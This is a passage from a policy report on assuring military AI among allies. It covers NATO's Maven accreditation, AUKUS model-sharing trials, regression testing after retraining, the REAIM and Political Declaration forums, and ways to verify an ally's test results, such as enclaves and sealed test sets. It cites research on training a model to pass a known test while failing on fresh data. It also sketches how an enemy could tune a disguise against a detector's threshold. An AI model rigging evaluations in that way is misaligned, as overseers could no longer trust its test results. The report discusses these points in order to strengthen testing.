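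None of this establishes how often Maven's suggestions are wrong. Security accreditation concerns whether a system can safely hold secrets. The requirements may have included accuracy, but NATO has not published them. The command tested Maven "extensively" during 2025 and in a large exercise in 2026. According to the general who runs the exercise centre, Maven automated scripting and the opposing forces' responses in that exercise. This sounds more like help with running the exercise than a test of whether Maven can distinguish a school from a barracks.

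David says the project is building "the audit trail" for data, which records where each item came from, how software processed it, and when it changed (Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*). This record would help an investigator, and it goes further than anything in NATO's public principles. After Minab, an investigator would also want it to include the date a person last checked each entry.

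Maven belongs to the NATO Enterprise, so its owners are supposed to assess it against the principles. The announcements of the purchase and of the June milestone mention neither a self-assessment nor the review board. A self-assessment may exist, but a single one would not be enough for long. Staff have built about 50 applications on the platform, and it already runs models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, with more planned. David hopes full accreditation will let NATO change the software quickly without repeating the process each time. This is sensible for security checks on small changes, but somebody would still have to retest Maven's outputs whenever NATO adds a new language model.

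### Whether allies should accept each other's certificates

Johnson hoped the shared toolkit would lead to reciprocity. If another country certifies a model and its process is aligned with the American one, he said, "we may not have to run it through our process". If each of NATO's 32 members fielded one AI system and every other member wanted to check it, allies would have to carry out 992 checks. Full mutual recognition would reduce that to 32, sparing allies 960 checks that they will not have time for if they have to connect their systems in the first days of a war.

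A system acceptable to one country may be unacceptable to another. *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework* (2025), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that the application of NATO's principles varies greatly with the setting, and that "context is everything". Allies' legal obligations also differ. Most belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, but the United States does not. A Dutch navy that uses its detector to find smugglers may tolerate an error rate that would alarm a Danish captain who might fire on a target. Another problem is that a company selling to several allies would seek its certificate wherever it was easiest to get.

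Johnson's condition that the processes be aligned has become harder to meet. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says that Europeans assumed the weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles, but that Washington has since set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to move faster. A European ministry that recognised American certificates in 2024 would now have to check whether they still mean the same thing. British rules already require an officer to be satisfied with foreign AI before British forces use it.

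NATO's approval of Maven also did not settle whether its members would use it. France and Germany opted out, and France built an alternative called Arcadia (Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026)). The Netherlands was still evaluating Maven when NATO declared it fully operational (Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026)). One concern is dependence on an American supplier. Palantir says that neither it nor the American government can switch the system off, but certifying how the software was built would not prove that.

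Allies therefore cannot be expected to recognise each other's certification in full, but they could recognise part of each other's work. The source of the training images, the version tested and the number of trials are the same whichever country uses the drone, but the acceptable error rate, the legal review and the relevant weather differ between countries. The Danish navy could accept the Dutch records and calm-water results, then run its own winter trials and make its own decision about risk. To do this, it would need the Dutch test reports, or at least a good summary of them, as well as the certificate.

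## The AUKUS trials of shared models

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have gone further than NATO by exchanging the models themselves. An ally that holds a model can test it on its own images and drones instead of relying on a certificate. The three countries exchange models under AUKUS, a security partnership they announced in 2021. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and Pillar II covers other advanced technologies, including AI. Most alliances share far less technology, so what works for these three may not work elsewhere.

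### From Upavon to California

On 28 April 2023, drones from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States flew as a swarm over Upavon airfield in southern England to find and track military vehicles. Savage's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial* lists a Challenger 2 tank and an Eastern Bloc troop carrier among the vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) claimed several world firsts. Engineers retrained models while the drones were in the air, and the countries exchanged models and ran them on one another's drones.

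The next big trial took place in February and March 2024, according to Janes, during the US Army's Project Convergence exercise. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* describes one mission in which a British drone found opposing forces, a second drone took detailed pictures, and a uniformed "AI officer" checked the result before an Australian drone carried out a simulated strike. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI, said that each nation used to train its own models on its own data for its own platforms, but that the three could now use "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms". She also said that teams in the field could collect data, train a model, test it and adapt to unexpected threats in under ten hours.

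The partners extended the sharing in October 2024, when they remotely controlled one another's uncrewed systems between Australia and the United States. In a July 2025 trial, an Australian patrol aircraft ran jointly developed algorithms on data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says these algorithms help crews find submarines faster than people could alone, but gives no figures for speed or false alarms.

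In March 2026 soldiers flew as many as six drones at a time over woodland on Salisbury Plain, compared with two in earlier exercises. An Australian defence scientist said the partners could retrain models in the field and exchange them rapidly "through common standards" (Australian Department of Defence (2026)). According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three armies also linked their servers, shared training data and worked on common rules for what a swarm may do. The most recent trial, of autonomous and crewed maritime systems, was under way off southern California in October 2026 (Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*).

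The governments have disclosed how many drones flew and how quickly engineers retrained the models. They do not appear to have published detection rates, false alarm rates, numbers of trials or comparisons of a model's performance before and after retraining. The Salisbury Plain experiment ended with assessed missions, so performance scores presumably exist.

Without such figures, the public must rely mainly on officials' accounts, which tend to be enthusiastic. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes the 2024 trial as the "first time" the three nations had tried integrating autonomy and AI, and also compares it with the trial of April 2023. But the House of Commons Defence Committee called progress on Pillar II "inadequate" in April 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), and wanted any expansion to more countries put on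 hold.

In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros proposes judging Pillar II by demonstrated performance against agreed operational requirements and by how quickly equipment reaches troops, rather than by the number of demonstrations. This would also help with assurance, because testers cannot judge whether a shared model is good enough until the partners agree on what it has to do.

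### Twenty-seven combinations

Suppose each of the three countries has a set of labelled ship pictures, a ship detector design and a patrol drone. Any design can be trained on any set of pictures and run on any drone, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. If each country has tested only its own pictures, design and drone together, there is evidence for only three of them. Pooling the pictures allows seven training sets (each country's alone, three pairs, and all three together), which raises the total to 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 combinations.

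Evidence from one combination of parts may not hold for another, even if each part worked well in its own country. The Australian pictures might come from a sharp camera in bright sun, while the British drone has a wider view, so a trawler covers a quarter as many pixels. A detector trained on the Australian pictures could then miss trawlers in the British drone's pictures, even though neither country made a mistake.

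It took about 3,600 error-free trials to show that a single detector had an error rate below 1% in each of twelve conditions. Doing the same for all 27 combinations would take about 97,000 trials, which no navy is likely to attempt.

The three countries could approve only the few combinations they expect to use. They could also choose their tests cleverly. In this plan, each cell gives the drone on which to test a detector with that design and those training pictures:

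| Training pictures | Australian design | British design | American design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian drone | American drone | British drone |
| British | American drone | British drone | Australian drone |
| American | British drone | Australian drone | American drone |

These nine tests include every pairing of pictures with design, pictures with drone, and design with drone. Each country has already done one of them at home, so only six are new. Software engineers call this pairwise testing. It can reveal any problem caused by combining two particular parts, such as Australian pictures and a British camera. It can miss a problem that occurs only when three particular parts are combined, and it doesn't measure the error rate for the 18 combinations that nobody has flown. A navy that wants to use one of those should still test it properly first.

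### What survives a retraining

A team that retrains its detector every ten hours could produce 16 versions in a week. Sablon included testing in the ten hours, but the announcement gives no details of the tests or how long they took. Dstl's general rule is to retest after any change, which would be unworkable if it meant repeating everything. However, some evidence does not depend on the model weights that retraining changes.

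| Evidence | Does it survive? | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the old training pictures | Yes | Record where the new ones came from |
| Tests of the drone's flight, camera and radio | Yes, if the equipment is the same | Check that the new model runs properly on the drone |
| Error rates | No, except as a baseline | Measure them again in each condition |
| Resistance to known decoys and attacks | No | Replay the recorded attacks |
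| Operators' skill at catching mistakes | Doubtful, because the mistakes may be of a new kind | Show operators a sample of the new mistakes |
| A human check before any strike | The check itself does, but not its success rate | Confirm that the new model cannot bypass it |

Most of the tests in the right-hand column can use stored pictures, so a team can prepare them before an exercise. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers rerun after every change. To build one for the ship detector, the three countries would agree on the pictures, the correct labels, the recorded attacks and a pass mark for each type of vessel and each kind of weather.

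Labelling images for the suite takes longer than running it. A drone pilot on Salisbury Plain called preparing the images "a mammoth task", whereas a processor that handles ten images a second gets through 6,000 in ten minutes. The three countries' drones can run the suite at the same time.

Suppose the old detector labels 5,700 of the 6,000 pictures correctly (95%) and the new one 5,760 (96%). A picture-by-picture comparison shows that the new version corrected 150 old mistakes and made 90 new ones. If 60 of the new mistakes are ferries labelled as warships, the navy should reject the new version and keep flying the old one. The new version would have met an overall pass mark, so the partners need separate pass marks.

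When engineers retrain a model in flight, as at Upavon, they could run the new version alongside the old one without using its output, and switch only after it passes its tests. The public accounts of Upavon do not cover what the engineers checked before the retrained models went into use.

Teams usually retrain in a hurry because they have met something new, such as an unfamiliar decoy, which a fixed test suite won't contain. They therefore need to hold back some of the new pictures from training and use them as a test. But a morning's flying might yield only 30 independent sightings of the decoy, too few to show that errors are rare.

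The test suite can also become less reliable if developers see their detailed scores 16 times a week, because they will start choosing models that scored well by chance. Someone other than the developers should run the tests and tell them little more than whether the model passed. The partners should also replace some of the pictures regularly, but keep enough old ones to compare model versions over time.

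An agreed test suite might also solve a paperwork problem. Under the British directive, a responsible officer has to be satisfied with foreign AI before British forces use it, and nobody can study a new file every ten hours. The officer could instead approve the suite, the pass marks and the permitted conditions before the exercise. A retrained Australian model that passed would then need no new decision unless the navy wanted to use it in a new region or for a new task. This seems the most practical way to allow rapid retraining while keeping somebody accountable for it, but it makes the choice of test pictures and pass marks very important.

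### Barriers to sharing the evidence

A test suite works only if the partners are allowed to share the pictures, or at least the results, with one another. Classification often prevents this. A British model is classified at least as highly as its training data, so a model trained on pooled pictures could inherit restrictions from all three countries. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* points out that uneven data sharing can also make the partners' systems behave differently in the same conditions.

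The people who would check the evidence need security clearances, which do not transfer easily between the three countries. The engineering company Mott MacDonald told MPs that British experts can lose their clearance while supporting an AUKUS partner and have to reapply when they return. The Defence Committee asked the government for a plan to fix this within six months.

Joint reports are harder to publish than national ones because each partner has secrets to protect. Britain reviewed its part in AUKUS in 2024, and ministers later decided against a public version to protect what American and Australian contributors had said in confidence (Parallel Parliament, *AUKUS*, 2026). A joint test report would probably face the same objection.

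Export controls are a separate barrier. American arms export rules cover technical data and services as well as equipment, so an engineer may need legal permission to explain to an ally why a detector fails in fog. Since September 2024, most defence trade among the three countries has needed no individual licence, but companies have to register, and the exemption excludes a list of technologies. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) reports that in one sample period the list kept about 18% of relevant requests outside the exemption.

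That average may understate the problem for AI. Officials have presented the list as intended to capture Pillar II technologies, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Even with intended reforms US defence trade rules threaten AUKUS cooperation*. They wanted to protect the advantages the three countries share, which is sensible because a leak from any one of them would harm the others. As a result, however, the most closely shared technologies can face the most paperwork. For example, the list includes classified equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, although the first major Pillar II project, due to start delivering in 2027, is to develop equipment for these vehicles.

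The three defence ministers promised in May 2026 to narrow the list (US Department of War, *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*), but no amendment had appeared by 1 June. Australian and American officials have also encouraged companies to use the existing exemptions instead of applying for licences by default, though the two departments acknowledge that this does not change the law (Australian Department of Defence, *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS*, 2026). A ten-hour cycle leaves no time for a licence application, so any permission to share test results would have to cover future versions of a model from the start.

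The countries also certify software differently. The Australian Institute of International Affairs warns that without aligned standards, interoperability could cause friction, especially when AI changes faster than the methods for validating it. A shared test suite would help because each country could apply its own limits to the same results, without needing a common certificate.

### The UK–Ukraine partnership

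Britain has a newer arrangement with Ukraine that mentions assurance. In the *Joint Declaration of Intent* of 24 August (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the two countries say they will work together on "co-developed models, secure data and compute pathways, and joint assurance". The declaration does not define joint assurance and is not legally binding. The two countries promised further arrangements within a few months, which could settle who tests a shared model and who may see the results.

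Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than five million labelled battlefield frames. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset.

These precautions are reasonable, but they complicate an audit. Anonymising a frame may remove the place, unit or time that a British provenance record should contain. If a company cannot keep a copy, Ukraine must preserve the exact frames it used, or nobody will be able to repeat the training after an accident. The two governments could deal with both problems by keeping dated copies and the full records inside the perimeter and letting cleared auditors from either country examine them there.

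Britain and Ukraine may also share the results with trusted allies, if both agree. A model trained on Ukrainian frames could therefore be used on a British drone in an AUKUS swarm. American and Australian testers could test the model with their common suite, but they would probably need Ukraine's permission to see its training data.

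## The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits as forums for exchanging methods

Few governments will ever exchange working models, as the AUKUS partners do, but many more are willing to compare how they write requirements, run tests and train reviewers. A community of practice among states lets them do this without disclosing their own systems, as the British AI officers' group does for its members. An official presents a method, others ask what went wrong with it, and participants leave with a checklist and a contact they can call.

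The largest such group consists of the states that endorse the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023, serve some of the same purposes and include companies, academics and activists.

### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled the Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, in February 2023. By 1 November that year, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By March 2024, 54 had. The highest public figure appears to be the "almost 60 nations" that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, gave in a speech reported by DefenseScoop. Endorsing states accept ten measures, including one on records that their own defence staff can audit.

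The endorsing states held their first full meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of these countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. About eight endorsers therefore did not attend.

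The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach, although an American defence official said that the United States did not want to impose its standards on countries with different institutions. Matthew Johnson, who had led the work on the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, took delegates through it and answered their questions. The toolkit was already public, and the chance to question him may have been more useful to the delegates than the document itself.

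The meeting was closed to the public. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, wanted governments to be able to discuss their challenges. An official is more likely to admit that a test plan failed if no journalist or supplier is listening, but the privacy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether anyone did. The public accounts mention principles, tools and good practices, but no test results for a particular system.

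Sixty delegations cannot do detailed work in two days, since speeches of just ten minutes each would take ten hours. The countries formed three working groups to do that work before the next full meeting, which they planned for 2025.

| Group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as a way to switch a system off |
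| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, and training for the people who use or approve AI |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and unintended bias |

The assurance group does not appear to have published anything. Its members may have circulated papers privately, but a supplier or a smaller navy outside the group cannot use those. Even a two-page list of what a test report should contain, such as the number of independent trials under each condition, would have been useful.

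The accountability group left a slightly fuller record. West (2024) wrote *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* to support Canada's work as the group's co-leader. Under the Declaration, personnel should "exercise appropriate care" with military AI, a phrase that has no settled meaning in the laws of war. West points out that the drafters avoided two better-known phrases, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment", after years of dispute over both. The vaguer phrase was easier to endorse, but its requirements still had to be worked out.

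West suggests that commanders and operators exercise appropriate care when they make a conscious decision about a system in a specific context. They must know what the system does, have trained on it, and understand the target, the surroundings and the law. Commanders need predictability, training and discipline to rely on a system for which they are legally responsible. West recommends that Canada write or revise its military doctrine accordingly. For the ship detector, this would mean asking whether the crew has trained on the version now installed. This reading is sensible, but it is one academic's, and the group does not appear to have adopted it.

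Work under the Political Declaration has probably stopped, at least under American leadership. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reported in July that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the Declaration. In February, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* had already described the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done".

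The American government does not appear to have explained the suspension. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a 2025 UN resolution on military AI, its diplomats rejected any UN effort to control AI but said they "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The Declaration, which the United States wrote, is engagement of this kind. The diplomats also cited the Pentagon's ethical principles as evidence that America sets the "gold standard". About three months later, the Pentagon's new AI strategy omitted those principles.

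Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported in June that a senior State Department official said conversations with allies about AI were still taking place. Suspending the Declaration's meetings does not cancel the endorsements, and other members could continue without the United States. This would be hardest for the assurance group, because the United States chose assurance as the subject where it had the most to offer.

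### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon had first tried a smaller group, the AI Partnership for Defense. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of CDAO, held the partnership's first meeting online in September 2020, on ethical principles. Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists 13 members: the United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

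C4ISRNET reported that the organisers had an "open door" to more allies, but that members planned to set admission standards before expanding. A researcher quoted in the article thought the Partnership could give countries access to larger shared datasets. Sharing data would go well beyond exchanging methods. Thirteen friendly governments are much more likely to agree to it than sixty, but there is no public sign that they did.

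Johnson still spoke of the Partnership as active in March 2024. Its status since then is unclear, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it survived CDAO's reorganisation. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, who led CDAO, said the office was helping NATO members and the Five Eyes intelligence partners avoid some of the Pentagon's mistakes, adding that "they don't have the experience that we do" (The Next Web, 2026). American officials evidently still pass on lessons, but this sounds more like teaching than exchange. The Pentagon could also learn from its allies, for example from how the British directive assigns a named officer to each side of a handover.

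### What states agreed at A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 endorsed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. About 60 countries had endorsed the outcome document of each of the two earlier summits, according to Horowitz and Kahn.

The 2026 text is more specific about records than its predecessor. In the 2024 text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, states committed themselves to "engaging in further discussions" about measures such as testing protocols and national oversight. In paragraph 18 of the 2026 text, REAIM invites states to "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", with mechanisms for reporting incidents and recording lessons. Paragraph 20 adds digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. After Minab, an investigator would want to know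 what an audit trail must contain, how long the military must keep it and who may read it, but the 2026 text leaves these decisions to each state.

Paragraph 23 covers voluntary exchanges between states. Governments may share information about their policies and oversight arrangements, along with their methods for assessing risks and conducting legal reviews, which check whether the law permits a new weapon. They should do so "where consistent with national security". Each government decides what that means, so none can breach the paragraph. The list omits testing methods, but states could exchange them as "good practices" under the next item, which suggests seminars, workshops and tabletop exercises.

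Another paragraph encourages each state to name a contact in the relevant departments, such as a chief responsible AI officer. This simple measure is important because a Kenyan official with a question about test reports needs to know whom to ask in Seoul.

Paragraph 11 warns of "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", and mentions artificial general intelligence as a possible case. It proposes advancing the field of assurance, but does not say what a military should do in the meantime. Paragraph 15 suggests an answer, calling for each system to be tied to defined uses for which testers have validated it. A military that followed this would not use a new capability until the tests for it were ready. The Pentagon's aim of fielding commercial models within 30 days of release would make that difficult.

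#### Why so few signed

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies (Free Press Journal, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). Attendees said that tension between the United States and Europe had also made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

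Neither the United States nor China signed, and neither appears to have given an official reason. America's objection to UN control does not explain its decision, because REAIM is outside the UN. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's account of its delegate's remarks, which do not explain China's decision either. The delegate called for weapons to remain under human control and for the UN to play its due role, and said China would "maintain policy transparency".

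According to Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, whose explanations are not official, China found phrases such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would entrench Western technological dominance, while the United States wanted to avoid constraints on its lead. Jin also argues that military secrecy makes any rules very hard to verify, so each country worries that its rivals will cheat. This is a good reason to hesitate over a binding treaty, but a much weaker reason to reject *Pathways to Action*, because a state that keeps better audit trails under it mostly helps itself.

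Many states would prefer to hold these talks at the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to convene informal exchanges on military AI, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States voted against and did not attend. Russia also voted against, but it attended. It called REAIM "destructive", and had not been invited to it. China voted in favour and supported a new UN process. Just Security reports that most states wanted such a process, and that several thought a working group should focus on specific topics such as how to design responsible systems.

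A consensus requirement might make such a group more acceptable to the great powers, since each could block a text it disliked. The requirement would hinder an exchange of methods less than it would hinder a negotiation, because thirty countries can attend a seminar on test design even if Russia blocks the final communiqué.

### What states can share safely

Canada told the UN that states need to balance the benefits of sharing technology against the need to protect capabilities that adversaries could exploit. This balance is easier to strike for methods than for technology, because a state can usually share how it examines AI systems in general safely, even though it usually can't do the same with its findings about a particular system. Much the same document can have one version that describes the general method and another that contains the findings.

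| Material | What a navy could share | What it should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A definition of "critical error" | The types of vessel its detector confuses |
| Templates | A blank system card | The completed card |
| Test protocols | Rules for choosing conditions and counting independent trials | The test pictures and the results for each condition |
| Reviewer training | An invented assurance case with planted flaws | A real case and the reviewers' objections |
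| Lessons | "A good average can hide a high error rate at night." | The error rate, the drone and the date |
| Thresholds | A method for setting them | The score at which the detector reports a warship |

Disclosing a detector's threshold can help an enemy evade it. Suppose a detector reports a warship whenever its confidence score is at least 0.6. An enemy disguises a missile boat as a trawler and tries the disguise on a similar public model, where the score drops from 0.9 to 0.55. An enemy who knows the threshold has good reason to stop improving the disguise, while one who doesn't know it can't tell whether 0.55 is low enough and has to keep improving the disguise or take a chance.

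A completed test plan can also reveal gaps in testing before anyone runs a test. If the plan covers fog and low sun but not snow, an enemy who sees it learns that testing in snow was left out. Navies should therefore exchange their rules for choosing test conditions rather than the final lists.

Readers can sometimes tell which navy a lesson came from even after its name has been removed. If sixty countries attend a meeting but only three fly drones over Arctic waters, a lesson about sea ice must come from one of the three, and a date might identify which. The contributor could leave out the place and date, wait until engineers have fixed the fault, or combine the lesson with similar ones from other countries. Each precaution also makes the lesson less useful. Readers would be more likely to follow the advice "Test every season separately" if they knew that the error rate had risen tenfold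 in winter.

States can safely share vocabulary, but agreeing on it can be hard. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, they disagree over whether a weapon must identify targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) trace such disagreements to states' interests in how many weapons any future rules would cover. Terms used in testing should be easier to agree on, since defining an independent trial doesn't restrict any state's weapons.

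Discussing fictional systems avoids most of these difficulties. During 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran a tabletop exercise at each of five regional consultations for the A Coruña summit. Participants worked through an invented scenario and considered what assurance they would want for electronic warfare equipment, swarms of reconnaissance drones and decision-support software. An official could insist on detailed logs for a fictional swarm without revealing whether any real swarm had them.

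A training course could also give teams of reviewers from several countries the same invented case for a ship detector, with ten planted flaws. If one team finds eight and another finds three, the second team knows what to practise and can ask the first how it found the ones they missed.

### Whether the forums produce more than general statements

Sceptics have a good deal of evidence. Bruun and colleagues find that many conversations on AI and security have remained exploratory, focused on terms and concerns rather than concrete remedies. The Declaration's assurance group has no visible output. The REAIM document with the most concrete recommendations received far fewer endorsements than the vaguer ones before it.

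However, most of the benefit of a community of practice comes after the meeting, when officials change procedures at home, and a final communiqué is a poor measure of that. The best available evidence on national practice is Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, UNIDIR's 2026 study of the five consultations. States told UNIDIR that they had made tangible progress since 2024. One had created a unit in its armed forces to check that military AI complies with the laws of war. Another had a national framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy. Others had written policies on AI risk or were drafting military doctrine on AI.

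These are much more specific than a statement of principles, but it is less clear that the forums caused them. Afina credits the "catalytic effect of sustained regional dialogue", but militaries everywhere were adopting AI in those two years and would have needed some new rules anyway. The states also reported on themselves, mostly anonymously, so outsiders cannot check the examples. The study names eight countries with national AI strategies, but some of them have only general strategies that might also apply to the military. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, paid for the study. The findings may still be right, but they are weak evidence that the meetings work.

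The operational examples that states presented at the consultations were success stories, such as AI for maritime surveillance and uncrewed systems that keep personnel out of danger. Officials understandably prefer to present successes, but their colleagues would probably learn more from a project that failed, as the American agencies in GAO's study of AI contracts could have learned from one another's mistakes.

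The forums may help states most with buying military AI. Most of the states consulted expected to purchase it from abroad rather than develop it, and many said they lacked the money or expertise to do so responsibly. A small navy has little power to make a large supplier provide test results for each condition. If thirty navies used the same system card template, the supplier would have a good reason to complete it and could collect most of the evidence just once. The navies would not need to tell one another what they had bought.

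Some practical documents already exist, but they were written by a research institute, UNIDIR, rather than by states. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a voluntary guideline for companies, and its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) helps governments write national AI strategies. An independent commission set up by the first REAIM summit also published a long report of recommendations in 2025. In *Pathways to Action*, states "take note" of that report without committing to follow its recommendations.

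Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Before then, each of the 35 endorsers could publish the name of its contact for responsible AI and one blank template that its testers use. Neither would reveal a weakness in any system, and other states could copy the template.

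## Proposals for checking an ally's evidence without seeing its system

States that compare test methods at a forum usually do not share their test results. Before a navy acts on reports from an ally's ship detector, it needs at least one test result for that detector and a reason to believe it.

State A says that its detector labels 96% of vessels correctly. State B wants to check this claim using 1,000 labelled images from its own waters, each showing one vessel. A won't hand over the model, because anyone with a copy could search for disguises that fool it. B won't hand over the images, because they show what its cameras can resolve and because A could train the model on them, which would make the test worthless.

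If the detector labels 960 of the 1,000 images correctly, B can be 95% confident that its accuracy on images like these is between about 94.6% and 97%. This calculation is easy, but running a secret model on secret images in a way that convinces both sides is harder. There are at least five approaches, which differ greatly in how much technology they need.

### A shared protocol

The two states write the test rules together. They define a correct label, list the kinds of weather and vessel a test set must contain, and decide how many frames of the same ship count as separate trials. Each state then tests its own detector on its own images and sends the other its score with a summary of the test conditions. Neither state shares its model or images, and the process takes a few meetings and some staff time.

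B still has to trust A to report the score truthfully. The protocol only ensures that the score means what B thinks it means, and that A did not, for example, leave out every boat under fifteen metres. This is more useful than it sounds, because mismatched definitions are probably a more common problem between close allies than lies.

B can also learn something from its images if both states run the same public ship detector on their own test images and exchange the scores. If the public detector gets 90% right on A's images and 75% on B's, B's images are harder, and A's detector would probably score below 96% on them. This is a rough guide, because A's detector may do well on the images that the public one gets wrong.

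### A redacted assurance case

Country A already has an assurance case for its detector, with the evidence attached. It divides the file into numbered passages, removes those that would help an enemy, and notes in each gap what kind of evidence was there. It gives the rest to its ally, Country B. B then sends two or three reviewers, with clearances that A accepts, to a reading room in A's ministry. The reviewers read the missing passages, take no notes away, and report only whether the evidence in each one supports the claim.

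Redaction gives A an easy way to hide a weak argument. The reviewers should therefore be able to see everywhere A has removed material, and the states should agree beforehand on facts that A may not remove, such as the version tested and the number of independent trials. The reviewers can also take home a hash of the full file. After an accident, B can ask for the file and use the hash to confirm that it is the one its reviewers read.

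A reviewer can find out where the 96% came from, which the score itself cannot show. For example, all of A's test images might date from one summer, or the testers might have dropped images they found hard to label. But reviewers cannot easily tell whether the records are genuine unless they watch A repeat part of the test. This kind of review also does not use B's 1,000 images.

The main burden is staff time. Three reviewers who spend two weeks on a case use thirty working days, not counting the wait for clearances, which has been a problem even within AUKUS. A's staff also have to redact a file that may run to hundreds of pages, and repeat some of that work after each major update.

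### A sealed test set

A and B could instead use a laboratory that they both trust, perhaps in a third allied country. A gives it the secret model, and B gives it the secret images and their correct labels. The laboratory runs the model on a computer with no network connection, tells both states the score, which directly answers B's question, and then erases everything.

The run takes less than two minutes at ten images a second. The laboratory is the expensive part, because it needs guards, clearances from both states and engineers who can get someone else's software to work. It also holds both states' secrets, so a single dishonest employee could betray both.

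Organisers of machine-learning competitions often use a simpler arrangement. B sends A the images without the labels, A returns its detector's answers, and B scores them. This needs no third party, but B has to reveal its images to A. A could also have analysts label the images by hand and submit those labels as the detector's answers, which would take perhaps a day for a thousand images.

A must hand over its model before it can learn anything about the images. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed how badly a test can mislead when the developer knows its contents in advance. They built training data from a test's examples, correctly labelled, and near copies of each example with wrong labels. A model trained on this data was right about the test examples and wrong about most others. In one case it scored over 99% on the test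 and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source.

The main experiments used decision trees and data such as employment and credit records, with only preliminary work on neural networks, so a ship detector may be harder to rig. An ally also has little reason to sabotage its own detector. But it might well tune the detector on images it has seen and unintentionally produce a smaller gap of the same kind.

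### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read the data inside or change the program. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program loaded in the enclave. In principle, the enclave can do the laboratory's job without any person seeing both secrets.

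Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed and built such a system in *Attestable Audits*. For A and B, it would work roughly like this:

1. A and B agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, creates an encryption key, and sends both states an attestation that covers the program and the key.
3. Each state checks the chip maker's signature and confirms that the program is the agreed one.
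4. A encrypts its model and B encrypts its images and labels, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the model on the images and calculates the score.
6. It releases the score with a second attestation, which contains hashes of the model, the test program and the test set.

Both states have to read the code because an attestation only identifies a program. If the program printed out A's entire model, the attestation would still be valid.

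*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a civilian trial of this approach. Anthropic supplied a model, the UK government's AI Security Institute supplied biology questions, and the organisation OpenMined ran the enclave. The evaluation took under two hours. The model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

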